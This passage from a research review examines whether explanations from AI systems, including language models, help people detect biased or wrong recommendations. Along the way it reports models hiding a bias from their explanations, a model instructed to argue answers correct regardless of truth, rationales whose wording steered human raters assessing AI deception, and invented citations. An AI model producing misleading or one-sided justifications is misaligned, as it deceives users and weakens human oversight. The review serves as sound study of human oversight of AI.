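The gendered highlighting met all four conditions for an explanation to expose a failure. It reflected the model, and people saw the bias, recognised it and acted on it. But it could not show them which recommendations to override, because "she" counts towards "teacher" whether or not the woman is a teacher. Highlighting task-relevant words gave no sign that the AI's errors followed stereotypes, and participants who saw it corrected fewer of the AI's errors about men than people without explanations did.

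Language models can leave a bias out of their explanations. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports a randomised audit of seven models that recommend doctors. The models slightly favoured doctors with names associated with women and ethnic minorities but never mentioned this in their explanations, so a patient reading one recommendation would have had no sign of a bias to correct.

### Explanations that showed race lowering a price

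In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) made the bias much easier to see. Their participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York for clients. An agent earned half the difference between the client's budget and the bid, but nothing if the bid was below the lowest price the host would accept. To do well, agents had to guess that price.

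One group worked alone. The other four received price predictions from a model with strong or weak racial bias, with or without explanations. The explanations coloured each feature of the listing based on SHAP values, red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. The researchers checked that in all ten tasks, the strongly biased model's explanations showed a relatively large price reduction when the host was Black. Participants saw two nearly identical listings in a row and learned that the second host was of a different race.

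The researchers expressed each bid as a share of the client's budget, then subtracted the average for white hosts from the average for Black hosts. A negative number therefore means lower bids to Black hosts. Across all five groups, 459 participants passed the attention checks and made plausible bids. These were the medians for those who had AI predictions:

| | All ten listings | Nearly identical pair |
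|---|---|---|
| Weakly biased model | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Strongly biased model | −0.082 | −0.032 |
| Without explanations | −0.011 | 0 |
| With explanations | −0.023 | −0.036 |

Bids were significantly less fair with explanations than without them. On a budget of $200, the median for the pair was about $7 less for the Black host. But these figures combine the two models. For the strongly biased model alone, the researchers report no significant difference between the groups with and without explanations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

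Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the bias look like a genuine pattern in the market. The pay rules may have encouraged participants to see it that way. Among real listings with similar characteristics, Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 and white hosts $161.80, so an agent could expect to earn more by taking race into account. The explanations showed the bias, but participants either didn't see it as a defect or chose to profit from it, and we can't tell which from their bids alone. The second possibility is plausible because participants in a study by Goyal and colleagues noticed that a lending model was unfair and still approved fewer women.

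Participants corrected part of the bias, since their bids were less biased than the model's predictions. When they then bid on ten more listings without AI, the groups no longer differed significantly. Ten tasks without feedback may have been too few for participants to learn the patterns in the model's predictions.

### Clinicians and heatmaps outside the lungs

Clinicians have more expertise than online workers and a professional duty to diagnose correctly. In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, according to The Hospitalist. They worked without AI on the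 first two cases, then saw AI predictions on six more. Three of those six predictions came from a biased model, according to Inside Precision Medicine. A randomly selected half of the clinicians (226) also saw heatmaps.

Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
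| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing more diseases that patients didn't have (lower specificity).

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The researchers had expected the problem to be obvious, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

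Clinicians apparently did not recognise the defect, even though it was visible in the heatmap. The heatmap highlighted the bones the model had relied on, but clinicians had to work out for themselves that those bones indicated the patient's age and that age had determined the prediction. They might also have taken the odd location for a peculiarity of the heatmap itself. Jabbour told the university that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. But the experiment measured diagnoses, so it can't rule out that some clinicians noticed the problem and followed the model anyway.

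The researchers had trained this model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. A real pneumonia model that gave age slightly too much weight would probably highlight the lungs most of the time, so its bias would be even harder to spot.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* offers more hopeful evidence from clinicians who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong AI prediction, their average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without them. Useful explanations should change confidence in this way, but the standard errors were large. The AI's mistakes also did not come from a planted bias, so the result concerns wrong advice in general.

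### Noticing an unfair risk score and using it anyway

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested whether people relied less on a model when its errors were more unequal. The 559 participants each rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime before trial. The AI based its score on age, criminal record and the current charge. Participants could see each defendant's race, but the AI did not use it.

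Some participants saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw the AI's score. The remaining four groups saw the score with one of these explanations:

- a full list of the features that raised or lowered the score;
- only the most influential feature in each direction;
- three altered profiles that would have reversed the AI's assessment, with changes to any feature;
- three such profiles with changes only to age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

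Ibrahim and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap between Black and white defendants in the model's false positive rate, which is how often it gave a high score to people who did not reoffend. The gap depended on which 30 defendants a participant saw. Participants' fairness ratings tracked this gap only in the group shown the full feature list, and even that group did not rely less on the model when the gap was larger. No explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in participants' own false positives compared with showing the score alone.

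The result for the full list may be unreliable because it was one significant association among five groups, and because it is unclear how a list that omitted race could have revealed a racial gap in error rates.

Only the profiles with changes to any feature improved ratings where the AI's score was wrong, but overall, ratings were slightly less accurate with these profiles than with the score alone. In every group, participants lowered the AI's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points when they saw only the score and 0.59 points with these profiles. One participant assumed the algorithm would be racist and "tended to downgrade its risk scores" for African Americans. Like many of the people who saw "she" highlighted, this participant compensated for a whole group instead of looking for individual errors.

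### A parole experiment with a misleading measure of fairness

An explanation that states the bias outright should make it easier to recognise than a heatmap does. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of this kind with 48 people in the United States, who granted or denied parole to fictional candidates. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which ethnic group, and how much each feature contributed. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

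The researchers report that the charts made decisions fairer. The absolute difference between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations alone and 11.1 with recommendations and charts.

These absolute differences also shrink when people make more decisions. Suppose an unbiased participant is right 60% of the time, which was roughly the average accuracy. If that participant judges four candidates from each group, chance alone produces an average difference of about 27 points. With eight per group it is about 19 points, and with sixteen about 14. The reported improvement is therefore about what we would expect if the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter, but this calculation suggests they did.

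Other results point to a small effect. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that was not significant, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The advice and charts were also simulated, so the charts contained no information that could have helped participants find wrong recommendations. A fair test would give every condition the same number of decisions and use a model whose bias caused some of its errors.

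### What happened with recruiters and bank staff

Professionals sometimes correct a biased model without any explanation. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. Its recruiters first saw a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they could check or skip before searching the database themselves. They could not see names, photographs or genders. The researchers divided the share of available women who were selected by the corresponding share of men, so 1 means equal rates:

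| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted when recruiters checked the AI's list | 0.854 |
| – from the list itself | 0.791 |
| – from recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

The candidates recruiters contacted from the AI's list were a more balanced group than the AI's top recommendations, and the recruiters' own searches improved the balance further. Parity was also higher among candidates whose details they had opened (0.783) than among those whose summaries they had seen (0.734). Unlike the travel agents, the recruiters could read full CVs and look for people the AI had not suggested.

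Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. Because use of the list wasn't randomised, these choices could account for the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. The ratio also compares the selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job, so it can't show whether recruiters corrected the right recommendations.

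In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) found that participants were equally likely to follow a fair AI and a discriminatory one, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination. According to a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that a fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it. The professionals did not distinguish between the two systems, so any benefit of the fair AI came from its better advice.

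People sometimes follow biased advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time, although without AI they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. The effect of biased recommendations evidently varies a lot between settings, so an organisation can't assume from someone else's trial that its own staff will resist them.

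### Designing a review of biased recommendations

An organisation must first decide whether to leave the correction to reviewers at all. In the bidding experiment, people made significantly fairer bids with the weakly biased model than with the strongly biased one, and Jabbour recommends checking models for bias before clinicians use them. An organisation should therefore compare recommendations across groups and repair the model where it can. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests combining explanations of a model's overall behaviour with group fairness measures. The explanations can then help developers find the cause of a gap the measures reveal.

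If a known bias remains, reviewers need to hear about it in plain words. "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" is easier to use than an X-ray with the collarbone highlighted. Disclosing the bias made lending decisions somewhat fairer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, but disclosure can also lead reviewers to adjust every case in the affected group. It may work better to mark the cases where the bias is most likely to matter and have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. None of these experiments tested that combination.

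Reviewers also need evidence from outside the model, because an explanation can show that a recommendation rests on bad grounds but not whether it is wrong. The Jobindex recruiters had full CVs and could search beyond the AI's list. A reviewer who has only a score, a chart and a minute for each case has little basis for judging the recommendation except a general suspicion of the model.

The organisation has to define a fair decision and make sure its incentives don't reward unfair ones. The travel agents earned more by predicting prices accurately, and nobody asked them to treat hosts equally. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under the EU's AI Act has to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A reviewer in hiring would therefore have to consider non-discrimination law, not just the fairness statistic the developer chose. The paper also notes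 that to call a decision biased, reviewers have to know what the unbiased outcome would have been, and they often don't.

Before relying on such a review, the organisation should test it on past cases whose outcomes are known, both with and without explanations, and count corrective and detrimental overrides separately for each group. If explanations increase both kinds of override, they have made reviewers more suspicious without helping them find the model's mistakes.

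## Catching wrong answers from a language model's written explanation

In the biography experiment, people who saw "she" highlighted learned that the model was biased but not which of its recommendations were wrong. A language model's written explanation might help more with judging individual answers, because it gives reasons a reader can try to check, but a model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

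Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how people cope with this. Eighty online workers, in five groups, each judged 20 claims from a collection that people had written to fool other people. Half the claims were false. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia for each claim, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation that it had written from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT, which was then the GPT-3.5 model, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. These were the workers' results:

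| | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People took less than half as long with the explanations as with the Wikipedia paragraphs, and were about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently didn't notice anything odd about the wrong explanations. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and just trusted ChatGPT.

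No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so we can't tell how much of the harm the explanation caused. People might have followed a bare "true" or "false" just as readily.

### Neutral and persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison group. Its 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person's income was above a threshold or, for students, whether they would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants, the comparison group, saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

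The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, although the researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. The type did affect how often people followed the AI. Surprisingly, only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level with a prediction alone (p = 0.03). The extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

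Explanations increased people's reliance on the model but not their accuracy. Exploratory analysis suggests this is because people also followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. Toning down a model's language probably wouldn't solve the problem, since a soberly written paragraph was enough to make people follow the model's predictions more often.

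The task gave participants little chance to do better, though. A student who works hard and rarely misses a class may still fail. An explanation can describe that student accurately and reason sensibly to a wrong prediction, and even the most careful reader couldn't tell from the text that the prediction was wrong.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Problems in mathematics and science have definite answers, and a wrong answer usually has a mistake somewhere in the working. Palod and colleagues showed 125 high-school graduates eight answers each to the engineering entrance exam problems. The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight were wrong. Each group of 25 saw one of the following:

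- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, which is its raw chain of thought;
- the answer with a summary of the trace, in at most 250 words, by GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation by another model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was;
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also by DeepSeek V3.

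The first three columns below are percentages. The last two show sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), which measures reluctance to reject an answer. Both are signal-detection measures calculated for this report from the first two columns.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
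| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The second column is the most important for catching errors, and we can check it against the precision and recall that the researchers report separately. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

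wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the answer alone, this gives 60.9% × 46.7 ÷ 53.3, or about 53%. The figures for the other groups, in table order, are 58%, 55%, 52% and 47%, so the two sets of figures differ by at most about one percentage point.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that they significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer, but their claim uses that same group as its baseline.

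People who read the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted almost 15 points more of the right ones, so they evidently got some information from it. The criterion also rose, so the trace made people more willing to accept answers in general, as the researchers say. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points.

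The experiment can't show whether any of these explanations makes people better or worse at catching wrong answers, because none of the differences in the second column is reliable. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 points either way, and the largest difference in the column is 11 points. The true margin is wider, because each person made four of these judgements and half of the judgements concerned the same two problems. The paper reports no significance tests. The increase in right answers accepted by people who read the trace would narrowly pass a simple test, but not one that corrected for the number of comparisons.

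It did turn up something interesting about which explanations people like. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had not produced the answer at all, so they could at best be a good guess at how R1 had reached it. (Whether R1's own trace is a faithful account is a separate matter.)

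When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A trace that a reader can't make sense of may therefore be a useful warning, perhaps because a model's reasoning gets messier on problems that are hard for it. The summaries seem to have lost most of this signal, since participants judged 57.0% of answers correctly when they found the summary helpful and 58.3% when they didn't. This is a little worrying because the big AI companies show users something like the summary.

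### Whether the reader can check the argument

The exam study deliberately used people who couldn't check the answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is the usual situation, and that it accounts for most of the disappointing results in the field. In the paper's view, an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer.

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. An AI predicts whether there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe the prediction. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlights a path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking one is quick. The check works whether or not the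 AI really found the path in the way the explanation implies, so they think an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone deciding about a single answer.

Checking an explanation is sometimes better at confirming an answer than at proving it wrong. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. Similarly, a model can give a bad written argument for a correct answer, so a reader who rejects every answer with a flawed explanation will reject some correct ones.

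Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, a prediction with a confidence score and no explanation had also worked. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves and knew how each experiment had turned out.

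The theory fits the evidence above fairly well. Nobody can verify a prediction about a student's exam from a table of facts. A claim about Neptune is easy to verify with the right Wikipedia passage, but not with ChatGPT's account of that passage. When people have both, they seem to know to check the passage. In a fact-checking study that Sun summarises, 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim.

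Cohen and colleagues provide a more demanding test because they tried written explanations on two kinds of problem and got opposite results. In both experiments, groups of 20 people each answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
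| AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | | |
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, the gap in error recovery could be due to chance (p = .055 in a test across all four groups with AI help). In the earlier puzzle experiment, the same people answered before and after seeing an explanation, and their accuracy on puzzles the AI got wrong was 33.7% both times. Neither experiment shows that written explanations helped people catch errors in the puzzles.

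On the LSAT questions, people who read the written explanations did best by a wide margin and were the only group to outscore the AI, which got 60%. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The contrast may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question, its answer options and the explanation are all text, so a reader can compare one sentence with another. A puzzle explanation describes a rule about shapes in words, which the reader has to translate back into shapes and test panel by panel.

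The two sets of explanations differed in format as well as in the kind of problem they addressed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model for three or four lines of logic behind its best choice. For the LSAT questions, they asked for a sentence or two on how each option related to the argument. LSAT readers, unlike puzzle readers, could therefore notice when the model's comment on another option made that option sound better than the one it had chosen.

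The models also differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, and the researchers sometimes gave it the number of shapes in the prompt because it had trouble counting them. ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions. The puzzle probabilities came from a specialised network that often spread them over several options. ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high probability even when it was wrong, which may be why probabilities were less useful on the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these factors.

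The LSAT paper prints the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error. The advantage in error recovery, unlike the advantage in accuracy, has no separate tests to support it. Also, nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI, so we don't know whether people with explanations did better than they would have done alone.

The result is also a problem for Fok and Weld's theory. Their table lists written reasons for logical-reasoning questions among the explanations that don't allow verification, and that entry cites the study from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations. Fok and Weld can reply, surely correctly, that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, the task and the text. But that makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures how checkable an explanation is before finding out whether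 it helped. One way to measure this would be to plant a mistake in an explanation and see whether readers can point to it.

### Pointing to the faulty step

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people recruited from university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and present each solution in six formats. They kept only the 27 problems that it got right in every format. For nine of these, they inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into one step of some of the solutions.

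Each participant then checked all six versions of one problem, some with a mistake and some without. At the end, participants chose the format they liked best.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Mistake located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain of thought with a score for agreement between several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
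| Plan, followed by the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The researchers conclude that people prefer the more structured formats but check the plain chain of thought better. The claim about preference has weaker support, because only two more of the 50 people chose the plan than chose the plain chain of thought. The false-alarm rates also rest on very few judgements, since each person saw each format once in this task. The percentages for the plain chain of thought and the series of smaller problems would fit 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24.

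The gap in locating mistakes is much harder to dismiss. People found nearly all the mistakes in the plain chain of thought and little more than half in the plan format. Perhaps the plan led them to check whether the approach was sensible rather than whether each step was right. People were partly right about what helped them. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating a mistake, and it came a close second in practice.

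The test differed somewhat between formats. For the general-knowledge questions, the researchers planted mistakes only in the series of smaller problems and in the template, because they couldn't do so cleanly in the others. Every participant also saw six versions of the same problem, so someone who had just read a sound version could use it to spot the mistake in the next. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, which made the task far easier than checking a page of R1's working. The results suggest that people can locate a mistake in a short, plain argument on a problem within their abilities, but they don't show how long an argument can get before people can no longer do so.

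### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation makes people too trusting, a natural remedy is to also give them reasons the answer might be wrong. Palod and colleagues compare this to asking a reviewer for a paper's strengths and weaknesses and leaving the decision to an editor. They say it was the only format they tested that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

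The figures support a weaker claim. People who saw both sides judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read the reasoning trace. Those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, but the difference between them and people who saw only the answer was 7 points, well within the margin of error. They also accepted fewer right answers than people who read the trace.

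The benefit might be small because the arguments against an answer can be too general. In one example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The case for the answer went through the steps. The case against it listed possible errors, such as forgetting a factor of a half or getting a sign wrong, without showing that R1 had made any of them. That kind of objection applies to almost any calculation, so it could make readers more cautious but could hardly help them tell which answers to doubt.

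Showing both sides might even make people who know the answer less accurate. Among participants who said they knew it immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. Among those who thought they could solve the problem given time, it was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with both sides. These subgroups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it would make sense for arguments to help most when readers can weigh them and haven't already made up their minds.

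Si and colleagues had tried the same remedy earlier, but without showing ChatGPT's verdict. Readers saw its case for and against each claim and had to choose a side. This significantly reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy was still no better than with the Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding a one-sided explanation to the paragraphs did not improve accuracy either.

Showing readers arguments for and against a claim works best when the argument for the false side is visibly weak. For example, only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, but ChatGPT's argument against this claim cited proposals for future missions as proof that there had been others. A careful reader can see that a proposal isn't a visit. A stronger model would presumably make fewer such mistakes when arguing for something false, which would make the false side harder to spot.

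Shi and colleagues tested a related form of help on a much larger scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. The raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which one the model favoured. Three raters judged each question, and the researchers used the most common answer.

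Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidates. But on the nearly 1,400 questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so raters corrected the model roughly 220 fewer times. On dangerous plans for the household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

The list of candidate answers on the screen often included the right one. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about which of two replies a user would prefer.

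In one of the deception questions, an assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three raters without help called this deceptive. When raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers, two out of three did not. In its rationale for the wrong answer, Sonnet wrote that the assistant "correctly states" that it lacks the information. Its rationale for the right answer began with "one could argue". Hiding the model's ranking does little good if the wording of its rationales reveals which answer it prefers.

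This comparison is observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so the conditions may have had different kinds of raters. The effect of the candidate answers also varied a lot between sets of questions. Accuracy fell most, by 26.3 points, on a set of factual questions that called for a web search. Sonnet had proposed those answers without searching, and raters who might otherwise have looked things up apparently accepted them.

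The big exception was a set of questions about bias, where accuracy rose by more than 30 points. The questions draw on legislation and medical sources and are about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. The set had only 120 questions, which just 13 raters answered without help and 21 answered with Sonnet's candidates. On the 58 questions held back for testing, raters scored 37.9% without help and 69.0% with the candidates, while Sonnet alone scored 84.5%. Raters probably improved because they followed a model that knew the subject better than they did. That is a good reason to use the model, but it isn't evidence that the rationales helped anyone find its mistakes.

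## Sources, highlights and internal signals as warnings of hallucination

A reader who can't judge a language model's argument may still be able to look up one of its claims. Some interfaces therefore link to sources, highlight doubtful words or state how confident the model is.

### Links, reasons and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested source links and written explanations separately. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants often looked for sources, and some became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

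The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with three source links, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

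The first two rows show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last row shows participants' accuracy, averaged over cases where Theta was right and cases where it was wrong.

| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
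| Participants' accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as one-sided explanations had in some earlier experiments. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, and people rated the wrong answers as much better justified (5.44 out of 7, compared with 3.90 for sources alone).

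Participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were more tempting than the right ones even without any support. This probably made the figure unusually high.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions evidently worked as a warning for some people, although differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation,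 so we don't know how often contradictions would have led people to reject right answers too.

### Whether people open the sources

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none and 19.5% when there were no links. The links may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. Even those who opened a link got 63% of these questions wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

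People seem to open sources even less often in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States. Panel members clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many Google results. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were less accurate.

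People's own reports suggest more checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States, and 94.7% said they checked chatbot answers some of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. The 94.7% can include someone who checks a medical answer once a month, so it is compatible with infrequent checking. Other surveys are less encouraging, including one cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

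An invented citation can do harm when nobody opens the link. Ryser and colleagues also cite experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but trusted the answers less once they checked the references. Expertise doesn't prevent the problem, since invented citations also get past authors and reviewers into published papers, as *GhostCite* (2026) discusses.

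Readers may need only one click to discover that a cited web page doesn't exist, but checking whether a real page supports the claim takes more work, because they have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to display that passage. This could save readers effort, but only if the software copies the passage directly from the source, because even wrong quotations convinced people in Si and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues used only real sources, so their encouraging result doesn't apply to a chatbot that invents sources.

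### How to compute a warning

Software can also look for signs of doubt in the model itself. One sign is that the model gives different answers when someone asks the same question again. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how much those answers differ in meaning. The software first collects several answers to one question. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" belong in one group. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula as

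SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ | prompt) log P(Cᵢ | prompt)

where Cᵢ is one group of answers. Suppose a model names the birthplace of a little-known chemist ten times, with five answers of Lyon, three of Lille and two of Nantes. If we use these shares as the probabilities, with natural logarithms,

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

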